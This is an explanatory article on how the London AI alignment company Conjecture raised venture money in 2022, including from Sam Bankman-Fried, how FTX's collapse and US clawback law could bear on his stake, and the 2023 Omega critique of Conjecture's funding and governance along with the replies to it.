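# Conjecture's 2022 venture funding, Sam Bankman-Fried's part in it, and later scrutiny

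## The 2022 investment and the case for taking it

Conjecture is a for-profit company in London that works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, announced it in April 2022 with money from well-known technology investors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. At the time, donors funded much of the research on alignment, often through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good and has its own grantmakers. Conjecture's founders raised money from investors instead, and within a day or two of the announcement, people in the field were asking why.

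Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the company, describes EleutherAI as a decentralised collective of volunteers who build and openly release large language models. Leahy had led the group, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, and Black was technical lead of its effort to train larger models. Alfour came from blockchain development. Leahy says the three spent close to a year preparing the company before they announced it. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of the company's UK filings, dates its incorporation to 9 March 2022.

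The founders explained their purpose in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, which Pablo dates to 8 April. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to arrive soon and to come from existing machine-learning methods. They therefore wanted to train and experiment on their own large language models, do conceptual work on problems such as deception by AI systems, and host independent researchers. They planned to pay for this with products. They had not chosen any yet, but suggested software services and tools for looking inside neural networks.

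### How venture investment works

A young company that takes venture capital sells new shares to an investor, who then owns part of the company. The company does not repay the money on a schedule. The investor gains if somebody later buys the company, or if its shares trade on a stock exchange, at a much higher price. Most young companies never get that far, so investors look for the few that might grow enormously.

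Bankman-Fried's own investments show what an equity stake gives an investor. *Inside Alameda's European startup portfolio* (O'Brien, 2023) traces the European holdings of Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX. In May 2022, Alameda paid $7.5 million for 14.14% of the British games company JustWontDie, implying a valuation of about $53 million. Each of the three founders held 16.67%, only slightly more than Alameda. A stake need not carry votes; the chief executive of SEBA, a Swiss bank, said Alameda held under 1% of it, with no voting rights. An investor also cannot ask for the money back. The crypto trading platform 3Commas made this point to worried customers after FTX failed, calling its deal with Alameda a straight exchange of cash for equity.

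Founders tend to lose control of their company as they sell new shares to raise money. Suppose they start with every share and sell new shares amounting to 20% of the company in each round. They hold 80% after the first round, 64% after the second, 51% after the third and 41% after the fourth. If each share has one vote, they lose their majority in the fourth round. Founders who want to keep it can raise less, sell at higher prices, or give their own shares extra votes, as Google's founders did.

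Very early investors often put money in before a company's shares are priced, an arrangement that matters for Conjecture's accounts. They pay for a right to receive shares later, usually when the company next raises money at an agreed share price. Until then they typically have no vote, and the company's accounts may record their money as a liability, much like a loan.

### Who invested, and how much

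In the announcement the founders claimed "VC backing" from seven people, "among others":

- Nat Friedman, who had stepped down as chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub a few months earlier
- Daniel Gross, an investor who had co-founded a programme for new start-ups
- Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, co-founder of the blockchain Tezos
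- Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla and before that a researcher at OpenAI
- Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of FTX

Conjecture's own website has the same list of seven, all of them individuals. People who invest their own money in young companies are usually called angel investors, and "VC" more often refers to funds that invest for others, so the founders were either using the term loosely or leaving out the name of a fund. They didn't say how much the seven invested, individually or in total, or what share of the company the investors would own.

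At least two of the investors had other ties to the founders. Alfour had set up the company Marigold in November 2020 to test and develop upgrades to the Tezos protocol. Breitman co-founded Tezos and sits on the council of the Tezos Foundation, according to SALT's *Arthur Breitman*. Alfour kept working on Tezos for a while alongside the new company, and Tezos Spotlight's *Dive Into New 'Kathmandu' Tezos Upgrade Proposal with Gabriel Alfour of Marigold* still introduced him as Marigold's lead developer later in 2022. Breitman very likely knew his work before investing. Friedman's tie is looser. The Decoder lists him among the funders of EleutherAI, but its report dates from 2023, when the group became a nonprofit, so he may have started funding it before or after he backed Conjecture.

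The size of the investment is uncertain. Leahy said soon after the announcement that the founders had been looking for an "~8 digit investment", so at least 10 million, but he gave no currency and did not say how much they raised. Omega, the shared pseudonym of two authors who criticised the company in June 2023, put Conjecture's 2022 funding at roughly $10 million, mostly from commercial investment. They sent Conjecture a draft before publishing, which gave it a chance to correct the figure. The job site Welcome to the Jungle lists two rounds of $10 million each, in February and October 2022, but cites no source for either.

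Conjecture's accounts suggest that it had raised more than $10 million by the end of 2023. Endole lists the company's balance sheet for December 2024 and the change from the year before, which together imply that it had about £7.7 million in the bank at the end of 2023, or nearly $10 million at the exchange rate of the time. By then it had been paying staff for well over a year, at salaries the founders had advertised as competitive with the largest technology companies. If it had received only $10 million, it could hardly have had almost all of it left. The extra money could have come from a second round in October 2022, an investment in 2023 or good sales. The October round is listed only in an unsourced entry on a job site, but it is somewhat plausible because Leahy told an interviewer, after the first round of hiring, that the company was already short of funds for people it wanted to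 hire.

The same accounts hint at the type of investment. Liabilities were about £21.1 million at the end of 2023, about £12.2 million more than the company's total assets. A year later they were £376,000. Cash fell by only £4.8 million over that year, so Conjecture did not pay off the debt from its cash. A natural explanation is that investors had paid for a right to future shares and received those shares in 2024. Forgiven loans, or loans repaid with new investment, would produce similar figures, and Endole does not break the liabilities down. If the first explanation is right and covers the 2022 money, the early backers may have had no votes during the company's first two years.

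The label "seed round", the usual name for a company's first substantial investment, comes from Welcome to the Jungle, which applies it to both of its entries. The founders did not use it in the announcement.

### Why not take donations?

In the announcement, the founders argued for taking investment roughly on the grounds that a company with products can raise money faster than a charity, and that the more investors it appeals to, the more freely it can choose those who support its mission. Money on that scale would let it promise researchers years of security in which to develop their ideas. Leahy later told an interviewer that other reasons included easier hiring and an income that would outlast any one donor's interest. He added that the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making programme funded by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, was advising nonprofits to consider becoming for-profit.

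The founders then invited questions on the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, over the weekend of 9–10 April. Leahy gave most of the answers in the session, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked the sharpest questions about money. He doubted that products would help because EA donors such as FTX seemed to have plenty of money for work like this, products take a lot of effort to build and maintain, and profitable products are especially likely to speed up the race between AI developers.

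Leahy replied that money from grantmakers came with far more hurdles and "strings attached" than money from the investors he had met. He said Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund were good at small and medium grants but had not been interested in giving an eight-digit sum to an unproven team with unusual research ideas. The Future Fund had not existed when the founders started looking for funding. He acknowledged that donors' habits seemed to be changing, and that some of the founders had expected investors to be more demanding than they were. The founders might have chosen differently, he said, if investors had been stricter or if there had been more time before AGI.

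The point about grant size is the most persuasive. A donor in the same thread offered between $100,000 and $1 million, and even the top of that range is a tenth of the smallest eight-digit sum. The point about strings describes private negotiations, and neither the investors' terms nor the grantmakers' conditions are public. It also compares constraints that apply at different times. A grantmaker usually asks at the outset what the money is for. An investor can be relaxed about that in the first year, because the pressure comes later, when the company has to show growth to raise another round.

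Perez's example was also awkward, because he offered FTX as the alternative to outside investors when its head had already invested in Conjecture. Leahy's answer explains the order of events, since the founders had begun raising money before the Future Fund opened, but it leaves open whether anyone asked Bankman-Fried for a grant once that was possible. Leahy said a contract from Open Philanthropy and FTX for $200 million a year of alignment work would change the plan. That was many times anything Conjecture is known to have raised, so the condition committed him to very little.

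### Would products get in the way?

Leahy answered the second objection by saying that Conjecture would sell software as a service, meaning programs that customers rent over the internet. Teams largely independent of the machine-learning engineers would build these products on top of the company's internal models. He said the products would take little away from alignment research and bring in much more money than the company could otherwise get. Another participant, Chris_Leong, asked what percentage of staff would work on products and what percentage on safety. Leahy repeated the point about separate teams and gave no number.

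The claim that the planned separation would keep research from suffering was a prediction, and Leahy's own answers that weekend show where the separation might be incomplete. Perez had also asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment group in California. Leahy said one difference was that Conjecture trained its own large models, and he gave three reasons: full control over the models makes for cleaner experiments, some behaviour may appear only in models close to the best available, and such models would help with products. The engineers who trained the models would therefore be serving both halves of the company, even if other people wrote the software that customers saw. Training large models was also a good part of what made Conjecture expensive to run.

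Perez also asked why the founders didn't join an existing organisation that already had the computing infrastructure. Leahy answered that their research ideas were too different from other groups', and that newcomers can't join an established laboratory and ask for a team to pursue such ideas. He expected the experience from EleutherAI to keep the cost of training models down. This is a fair case for independence but a weaker one for products, since an independent group could in principle have started smaller, on grants, with other people's models. Leahy would presumably have called this too slow. He wanted to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many small research teams working in parallel, and he thought investors offered the quickest way to raise that much while leaving the founders in charge.

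Evan R. Murphy asked how long Conjecture had before its investors expected a profit. Leahy gave no date. He said the company would spend its first few months on infrastructure and models, then try out prototypes and develop whichever proved most popular or useful. The investors, he said, were looking for progress more than profitability, and AI was moving so fast that it would make no sense for them to insist on a main product yet. He was describing the investors' views in April 2022 and did not claim to know what they would want in 2024.

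### The race between developers

Perez's third objection concerned race dynamics, the pressure on each AI developer to move faster because its rivals do. A company that earns money from AI can attract imitators and investment to the industry, and may be tempted to improve its models to keep its customers. Those improvements make AI systems more capable, whether or not they make them safer.

Leahy did not think this had to happen. He thought existing models could already support far more products than anyone had built. A company could do well by testing product ideas quickly, even if its models were no better than its competitors', and many companies could do this without competing with each other at all. He thought competing on capabilities was very hard and not in Conjecture's interest.

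This was an important forecast about the market. In the same answer Leahy said that "keeping up with the pace" of progress would be more than enough for new products. But the pace was fast, and a company that keeps up has to train or obtain better models every year. Even if it stays behind the leaders, it can add to the demand for chips and engineers, and to the impression that there is money to be made. The founders had promised to study advanced models "without pushing the capabilities frontier", which rules out being first but not being a close second. They proposed no test by which an outsider could tell when the company had pushed the frontier.

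A user named Ofer pointed out that Conjecture's website called it an "artificial general intelligence company" and asked how it would convince the companies pursuing AGI that it was not competing with them. Leahy called the wording overzealous and promised to change it. He said he knew of no reliable way to prove that Conjecture was not competing, beyond saying so and acting accordingly in public, and he asked for suggestions. He also acknowledged that people he had consulted before the launch had raised concerns about the company's for-profit status.

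The founders made firmer commitments about publication. Conjecture would keep its research and models private by default and release them case by case, after an internal review. Leahy thought it almost certain that serious alignment work would uncover ways to make models more capable, and he did not want to spread these by accident. The founders also promised to consult researchers in the field about a product's risks before releasing it. Outsiders could check some of this, since they would notice a released model or a consultation. Privacy would keep a discovery from rivals, but it would not address the other half of Perez's worry, because the company could still use the discovery in its own products.

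### Complete control

Much of the case depended on the announcement's claim that the founders "retain complete control of the company". If that was true, investors who hoped for growth could not force it. When Ofer asked what the claim meant, Leahy replied in the comments that the founders had a supermajority of the voting shares, well above half, though he did not give the fraction. (Under English company law, three quarters of the votes are enough to rewrite a company's constitution.) He held the board's only seat and would have a triple vote if the board ever grew. The founders had told investors that they never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public, and they meant to keep it "preferably indefinitely".

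In April 2022 the founders held the votes and the board's only seat. They intended to keep that control, but this is hard to reconcile with their wish to scale to a billion dollars, because each large round sells more of the company. To keep control and raise that much, they would need extra votes on their own shares or very generous investors. Endole's list of filings shows that the board later grew, with Black a director by April 2023. Ofer had also asked whether shareholders could sue if the company acted against their financial interests. Leahy's reply addressed votes but not lawsuits.

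Founder control protects a mission from investors but not from the founders themselves. A participant with the username Chinese Room asked what would keep Conjecture on humanity's side if it were the first to build an AGI that it could understand and direct. Leahy answered that he would bind himself irrevocably if he could, but that no mechanism for doing so existed and most attempts were "security theater". He pointed to his past conduct and pledged "to remain in control of Conjecture and shape its goals and actions appropriately".

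That was the most personal commitment of the weekend, and Ofer asked whether Leahy meant it literally. He also asked whether the other founders would make the same pledge if their shares were needed to keep the founders' majority of the votes, and whether Leahy could hand control to someone else if he had to. The thread has no reply from Leahy.

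## The collapse of FTX and Bankman-Fried's stake

Bankman-Fried's money could have reached Conjecture in two ways. He had invested in the company by the time of its April 2022 announcement, and a few months later Conjecture sought more money from EA donors, including his Future Fund. It is not clear whether the Future Fund gave anything. The difference between an investment and a gift became important when FTX went bankrupt, because a bankrupt company can usually recover a gift more easily than a payment for shares.

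### The request to EA funders

In August 2022, Conjecture shared its plans with the Future Fund team and about 15 regrantors, people authorised to recommend or make grants from the fund's money. The company disclosed this in its June 2023 reply to Omega, where it complained that someone had leaked the discussions. It said the funders had examined it more deeply than almost any other organisation in the field. It did not say how much it had asked for or what the fund decided.

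According to Omega, Conjecture tried to raise a Series B, normally a start-up's third large round, from investors sympathetic to EA. The round "largely failed", and the company turned back towards venture capital. Omega gave no source or date, so the August talks may have been part of this round or a separate attempt.

A Series B is a sale of shares, so Conjecture may have wanted investment as much as grants. The FTX Future Fund could have offered either, since it made both. Its published awards included a $10 million investment in the vaccine company Helix Nano.

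Conjecture described its fundraising similarly in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), dated 23 November. It had given priority to the established alignment funders, which took much longer than expected. Senior staff lost research time to fundraising, and for a few months the company spent too much effort making its research easy for funders to follow. In hindsight, it thought it should have built products earlier and focused more on venture investors. This seems odd, because Leahy had already argued in April for choosing investors over grantmakers.

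He was largely right that grantmakers seldom gave large sums. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out about $12 million in 327 grants over sixteen months, an average of about $37,000. The Future Fund had made much larger grants, including $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and almost $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Few other EA funders could have given Conjecture another eight-digit sum.

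Conjecture wrote that money for alignment was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", presumably meaning the collapse of FTX twelve days earlier. So the collapse probably did not cause the disappointing round, though it removed one of the few donors who could have made up the difference.

### The grants Conjecture received

Funders' records show that Conjecture did receive grants, mainly to host training programmes. Open Philanthropy gave the largest, $457,380, in October 2022, according to its *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022). The grant paid for office space and operations support for the London extension of MATS, a programme that gives new alignment researchers mentors and seminars. Open Philanthropy gave another $245,000 for the next group in April 2023, according to *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023). It also gave $223,569 for ARENA, a machine-learning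 engineering course for people interested in AI safety.

These three grants total about $926,000. They may have covered some of Conjecture's overheads, but none was for its own research agenda. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that the company also hosted Refine, an incubator for independent researchers, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Another important funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Conjecture does not appear in the fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) or its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). The lists cover most but not all of the fund's recommendations and don't show who applied. The largest award on either list was about $3.2 million, so even a successful application would probably not have met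 Conjecture's needs.

### The collapse

In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had let Alameda, his trading firm, use billions of dollars of their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day, and some university researchers never received the grants it had promised them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

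Some of the customers' money had gone into start-ups. Mathews (2022), in *FTX's venture investments in limbo with SBF in custody*, reported that the US securities regulator accused Bankman-Fried of using it for two $100 million investments. John Ray, the bankruptcy specialist who took over FTX, told Congress that the money for its venture arm's investments had most likely come from Alameda or the exchange itself. He also said that FTX lacked complete paperwork for roughly 500 investments. The regulator did not name the companies that had received customers' money.

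### What it could mean for a company he had backed

A bankrupt company's assets form an estate, which its new managers run for the benefit of the people it owes. The managers can sell those assets, including shares in start-ups. They can also try to recover, or "claw back", certain payments the company made before the bankruptcy.

US bankruptcy law lets an estate seek to recover payments from the previous two years that were fraudulent, or that the company made while insolvent and for too little in return. The estate can also use state laws, which often allow four years. Conjecture did not legally exist until March 2022, so anything Bankman-Fried paid it before the collapse fell well within both periods.

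Whether the estate can recover a payment also depends on what the payer received in return. For example, if an insolvent FTX company gave $1 million to a charity, the estate could demand the money back even if the charity suspected nothing, because the gift left less for creditors. If the company instead paid $1 million for shares in a start-up, and the shares were worth that much on the day of the sale, it exchanged one asset for another, and a start-up that acted in good faith could generally keep the cash. The estate would get the shares and bear the loss if they later became worthless. If the shares were worth only $200,000 on the day of the sale, the estate could try to recover the other $800,000.

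A very young company is hard to value, and Conjecture had no product in April 2022, so the fairness of the price is open to some argument. But other experienced investors had backed it, and if they invested on the same terms, that would be good evidence that the price was fair. The same reasoning should hold if Bankman-Fried bought a right to future shares, as Conjecture's accounts suggest he may have, since such a right also has value.

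Ownership of the stake also depends on whose money paid for it. If an FTX or Alameda company paid, the stake belonged to the estate. If Bankman-Fried paid from his own legitimate funds, the stake was his and the estate had no direct claim to it, but the US government could seek it as part of the roughly $11 billion that the sentencing judge ordered him to forfeit. If he paid personally with money taken from FTX, the estate could try to trace the money through him to Conjecture, but the law protects a later recipient who gave value in good faith and did not know the transfer could be undone.

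The announcement lists Bankman-Fried among other individuals, which may suggest that he invested personally. This is weak evidence, because he and his staff invested through several companies, and Mathews describes deals made "for FTX or Bankman-Fried". A founder might well have named him even if the money came from Alameda.

The estate also had limited time to sue. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the deadline for claims against grantees as November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. The same US limit applies to clawback suits against companies. A recipient could still face a claim if the estate had already sued or the two sides had agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand added that other countries' laws might allow longer, though another commenter doubted that the recipient's location mattered. English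 courts also generally won't enforce a US clawback judgment against a London company that wasn't present in the United States and didn't take part in the case.

### How the estate treated others

For most start-ups, the estate was more likely to sell its stake than to claw back the investment. Mathews wrote in December 2022 that it was unclear whether the estate could recover venture investments, while Ray was already preparing to sell some of them. The founder of Paragraph, which had taken money from FTX's venture arm that October, said no investigator had contacted him.

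The sale of the Anthropic shares shows why an estate might prefer to keep its shares in a company rather than get the original investment back. Alameda had put just under $500 million into the AI company, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic kept the original investment, and FTX's creditors received far more than they would have if the company had returned it.

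Weiss (2023) reported in *'Invest in them or some stuff, idk'* that FTX's estate sued K5 Global, an investment firm, and its two founders for $700 million in June 2023. Bankman-Fried had met the founders at a dinner party in February 2022 and written in an internal note that they could provide "infinite connections". Within weeks he had signed what the estate called a bare-bones agreement and sent the firm $300 million. The firm received another $400 million by September. K5 replied that it had believed Bankman-Fried was legitimate and that the suit had no merit.

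The suit shows that the estate could still pursue a recipient after the investment had been sold. But the estate's complaint was largely about how carelessly the deal was made and how personal the relationship was. Nobody has described Conjecture's round in those terms, and the sums were far smaller. If Omega's total of roughly $10 million is right, Bankman-Fried's part was at most a seventieth of what K5 received, and probably much less, since there were at least six other investors.

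A start-up that took advantage of FTX's emergency to buy back its shares cheaply was in a weaker position than one that left them with FTX. The crypto company LayerZero announced in early November 2022, just before the bankruptcy, that it had repurchased its shares from FTX, and the estate sued the following year to undo the deal.

Charities were more exposed to recovery claims than start-ups because they had usually given nothing in return for the money. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 summary of an independent examiner's findings, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. It started with the largest of over 1,200 donations, and its lawyers concluded that recovering the smallest would probably cost more than it brought in. Stanford University agreed to return all of its FTX gifts, reportedly $5.5 million, after talks with the estate's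 lawyers, according to Pollard and Randles (2023) in *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*.

### What happened to the stake

Conjecture's announcement did not state the size of Bankman-Fried's stake or who legally held it. The company's retrospective, written less than two weeks after the bankruptcy, does not mention him or FTX by name. Neither document indicates that Conjecture returned the money, that the estate reclaimed it or that anyone bought the stake.

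The stake might be listed in a leaked spreadsheet of Alameda's investments. Bankman-Fried had shown the spreadsheet to possible rescuers as FTX failed, according to Semafor's *The FTX spreadsheet you haven't seen belongs to Alameda Research*. The Block's *Analysis of Alameda's and FTX's Venture Portfolio* (2022) counted 473 investments worth about $5.3 billion and warned that the list might be incomplete. Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, found 16 European companies in the spreadsheet. An entry for Conjecture would suggest that an Alameda vehicle held the stake. The lack of an entry would prove little, because an investment Bankman-Fried made personally would have no reason to be listed.

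The UK filings don't settle it either. By early 2026, Endole counted only one shareholder in Conjecture Ltd and listed Leahy as its only director and the only person with significant control, a category that mainly covers people with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. This is hard to reconcile with seven named backers, particularly if their rights became shares in 2024. The investors might hold shares in a parent company, or Endole's count might be incomplete, so the count doesn't prove that Bankman-Fried's stake had disappeared.

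### What a recipient owes the victims

Even Omega, who criticised Leahy's character at length, did not suggest that Conjecture's founders knew about the fraud. A company that took the money innocently may be safe from a lawsuit, but it still faces the ethical question of whether to keep the money and what it owes the people it came from.

Soon after the collapse, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its $1.25 million grant belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and returned it in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. ARC acknowledged that the decision was easy for it because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace the money. It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially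 on projects they would not otherwise have started.

ARC had also said that it might change its mind if the customers got everything back. Under the plan that a court approved in October 2024, most were due about 119% of what their accounts had been worth in dollars on the day of the bankruptcy, which was full repayment by that measure. But cryptocurrency prices had risen sharply since the bankruptcy, so many received less than their coins would have been worth.

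Returning the cash is less obviously right for a company that sold shares. A commenter on *FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite*, a post about what to do with leftover FTX grant money, argued that repayment does less harm to a charity than to a business that gave something of equal value in return. A charity that receives $500,000 for cancer research and spends it on cancer research has fulfilled its purpose, while the business would lose both the money and whatever it had provided. Conjecture had provided shares. If the estate holds them, the victims already have what their money bought, and Conjecture would pay twice by also returning the cash.

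The problem with this argument is that FTX's customers never chose to invest in a start-up. Ray expected Alameda's investments to be worth "a fraction of what was paid for them", and it seems unfair for depositors to bear that loss while the start-up keeps the benefit. But requiring a start-up to refund the full price would make it insure its investors against their own crimes, at the expense of its staff and other shareholders. It seems reasonable to ask the start-up only to honour the stake, give its current holder the information needed to value it, and not use a forced sale to buy it back cheaply.

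Conjecture could probably have afforded to return the money, since an early investor's contribution may have been a small part of the cash it still held at the end of 2023. But if the estate or the government obtained the stake on fair terms, the case for also returning the money is much weaker than it was for ARC's grant.

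## The 2023 Omega critique and the replies to it

The most detailed public criticism of Conjecture's funding was Omega's *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), published on the Effective Altruism Forum and the discussion site LessWrong on 12 June, seven months after FTX failed. Omega worried that investors who wanted a profit, whoever they were, might pull Conjecture away from safety. They named Bankman-Fried only in a list of the company's investors and made no argument about where his money came from.

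By their own account, Omega were an AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the EA community. They were reviewing safety organisations with more than $10 million a year in funding, and had started with Redwood Research. They said that most criticism of such organisations circulated in private, so newcomers tended to choose employers by prominence. Omega stayed anonymous to avoid retaliation, and warned readers not to assume that Omega were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

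Most of the post covers subjects other than money. Omega also thought that Conjecture's research was weak, that it had hired too fast, that Leahy was careless about accuracy and that staff took criticism badly. They first advised people against working there, then softened this to a preference for most other safety organisations. They revised the post until 16 June but barely changed the argument about profit. The quotations here are from the 16 June version.

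### The argument about profit

Conjecture's founders had said in 2022 that investment would let them grow quickly while staying free to do alignment research. Omega doubted they could have both. Investors put in more money when a company's results impress them, and they often want votes and board seats in return. As far as Omega knew, many of Conjecture's backers had little interest in alignment, so the company would have to show a path to profit to raise more money.

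This part of the argument applies even if the founders never lose a vote, because they cannot make investors invest again. The control that Leahy described in 2022 protects a company from its existing shareholders, but a company that spends more than it earns also has to satisfy future investors.

Omega argued that if a Conjecture product succeeded, a competitor could probably copy it, and might improve on it with the strongest models on the market, such as those OpenAI rents out. To keep up, Conjecture would have to train equally strong models, which would add to the race, or pay a leading developer for access, which would help fund that developer. Omega also expected any successful product to attract more investment to AI in general.

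At the time, Conjecture's product was Verbalize, a transcription service released in early 2023. Omega estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. Verbalize struck them as easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. They also listed three competitors. A commenter who had not tried Verbalize said it seemed able to tell speakers apart, which Whisper could not do without extra software. Leahy had hoped to compete in roughly this way, with better products instead of stronger models, though a competitor could copy this feature.

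Of the two ways of keeping up that Omega described, training a model close to the best available would be more harmful, because it would make Conjecture another competitor in the race. Renting one would send a small company's fees to a much larger company, to which they would make little difference. The argument is therefore much stronger if Conjecture was likely to train its own model. Omega thought it was, because they expected the company to "hit a wall" with its products and turn to larger language models.

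Omega based their concerns about Conjecture partly on EleutherAI, the volunteer group Leahy had led. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, had given EleutherAI computing power and then used the group's models to sell a commercial service. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had recruited much of his first team from the group's chat server. Omega suspected that EleutherAI had produced little safety research partly because it wanted to please its sponsors. They feared that Leahy was using a similar strategy at Conjecture, expanding before the research had succeeded and taking money from people with other aims.

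The comparison with EleutherAI is useful but imperfect, because volunteers can take openly released models and start whatever company they like, whereas Conjecture employed its researchers and kept most of its work private. Omega acknowledged that they felt better about Conjecture than about early EleutherAI because Conjecture focused explicitly on alignment, and they thought it contributed far less to the AI race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

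Another commenter questioned whether more competitors speed up AI development. Training the best models is expensive, so more companies might spread the available money more thinly and reduce the profits that attract it. The commenter asked, for example, whether Anthropic's existence had brought OpenAI more funding. The answer depends on whether a new company takes a share of a fixed pool of investment or persuades investors to enlarge it. Omega assumed that a successful product would enlarge it, which seems more likely in a young industry, but gave no evidence for this.

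Omega's recommendation is also in some tension with their concern about Conjecture's investors. They wanted EA funders to withhold money until Conjecture had better governance and stronger research. But by their own account, the failed EA round had already pushed the company back towards venture capital, and another refusal would make it depend even more on the investors they worried about. Their advice could still work if Conjecture wanted EA money enough to reform, but they had also reported that the company could look for money elsewhere.

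### Ownership and votes

Omega believed that venture capitalists owned around a third of Conjecture and that the founders controlled most of the votes. They did not say where the one-third figure came from. If investors paid roughly $10 million for that share, they valued the company at about $30 million. Conjecture's accounts suggest that the early backers may still have been waiting for their shares in 2023, so the one-third figure could be an estimate of what they would eventually own.

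Suppose, for example, that the founders held the other two thirds, with one vote per share. If the company sold 20% of itself in a new round, they would fall to 53% of the votes. After a second such round they would have 43%, and the other shareholders together could outvote them unless the founders' shares carried extra votes. Neither Leahy nor Omega described such an arrangement.

Omega called this structure "notably worse" than OpenAI's at the time. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, which limited how much investors could earn. The nonprofit's board could in principle put safety ahead of profit, while at Conjecture only the founders could. Omega had less information about Anthropic, but thought its structure was probably also better than an ordinary company's.

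A commenter found it strange to hold up OpenAI as a model, since its original nonprofit structure had not stopped it from creating a for-profit company. The comparison looked weaker still that November, when OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not keep him out. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

### Springing governance

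Omega proposed what they called "springing governance". The founders would agree in advance on a trigger, such as signs that AGI was close or total investment above a set amount. Once that happened, an outside board would take control of the voting shares. The founders and investors would keep their financial stakes but would no longer decide what the company did.

This partly answered Leahy's 2022 complaint that he had no way to bind himself irrevocably. Springing governance would have been irrevocable only if the founders also gave up the power to repeal it before the trigger.

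A trigger based on whether AGI is close would be hard to check, because people disagree about that and the founders would have an interest in saying it was not. An investment threshold is easier to check, but a company could build something dangerous without reaching it. Omega also suggested that Conjecture choose a board it considered good, which would give the founders a lot of influence over who replaced them.

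The founders might also have needed investors' votes, because changing the company's constitution takes three quarters of the votes and they would have only two thirds. Investors might well object to a board that could put safety ahead of their returns. The founders could instead sign a contract about how to vote their own shares, but it would bind only those shares.

A good board could refuse to train a dangerous model, but it would still need another way to pay the staff. Its main advantage is that its members would not lose their own fortunes or their life's work if the company shrank.

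The commenter who doubted the comparison with OpenAI also asked how OpenAI's or Anthropic's governance was better than Conjecture's. Omega replied that both had stronger arrangements than Conjecture, whose policy of keeping risky research private had no legal force. Omega had pointed out in the post that Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could overturn the policy. The commenter answered that Omega still had not justified the proposed change of board. The policy's weakness is a reason to have some binding rule, but not necessarily the one Omega proposed.

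### Did investors and EA funders hear different pitches?

Omega also accused Conjecture of something more serious, presenting itself to investors as a product company and to EA funders as a safety organisation. They cited complaints from people they considered credible. Their one example came from an experienced safety researcher who remembered Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety.

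In the comments, Omega added that they had several sources, each of whom had spoken to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. Omega did not claim that any source was an investor or had attended a pitch. The sources had asked for confidentiality, so outsiders could not check how many separate conversations the accusation was based on.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, challenged this. He asked whether Omega had spoken to the investors, and acknowledged that he had not either. Current and former staff had told him that Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. As far as Hobbhahn knew, every investor understood what they were backing. He added that investors often care about more than the return, especially individuals investing their own money.

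Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought it reasonable to assume that investors want a profit unless there is evidence otherwise. The staff's account conflicted with that of Omega's sources, so somebody was probably wrong, but he saw no strong reason to think it was Omega. Shah's assumption about profit is a fair starting point for judging what investors wanted, but it is less helpful for judging what Leahy told them, since an investor can want a profit and still know that the company cares mostly about safety.

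Omega also cited the public views of one investor, Nat Friedman. He had expressed scepticism about AI safety on Twitter and strongly advocated open-source software, which seemed at odds with Conjecture's secrecy. This is evidence that at least one backer did not share the company's outlook, but not that Leahy misled him, since Friedman may have heard the whole plan and liked the team or the products anyway.

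The two sides ended up closer than they began. Omega clarified that they were not accusing Leahy of hiding his alignment plans, which he discussed in public. They claimed that the pitch gave the impression that products came first, and they acknowledged that Conjecture might have been more open with some investors than with others. Hobbhahn said that he could not tell which sources were right and that Omega's confidence had surprised him. Shah called both positions reasonable. When Omega asked how close Hobbhahn's sources had been to the negotiations, he said he couldn't share that.

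Another critic, apparently the researcher Ryan Carey, made the same accusation in the comments and said he had been thinking of writing his own critical post. This suggests that the story was circulating beyond Omega, but he gave no source and may have heard it from the same people Omega did.

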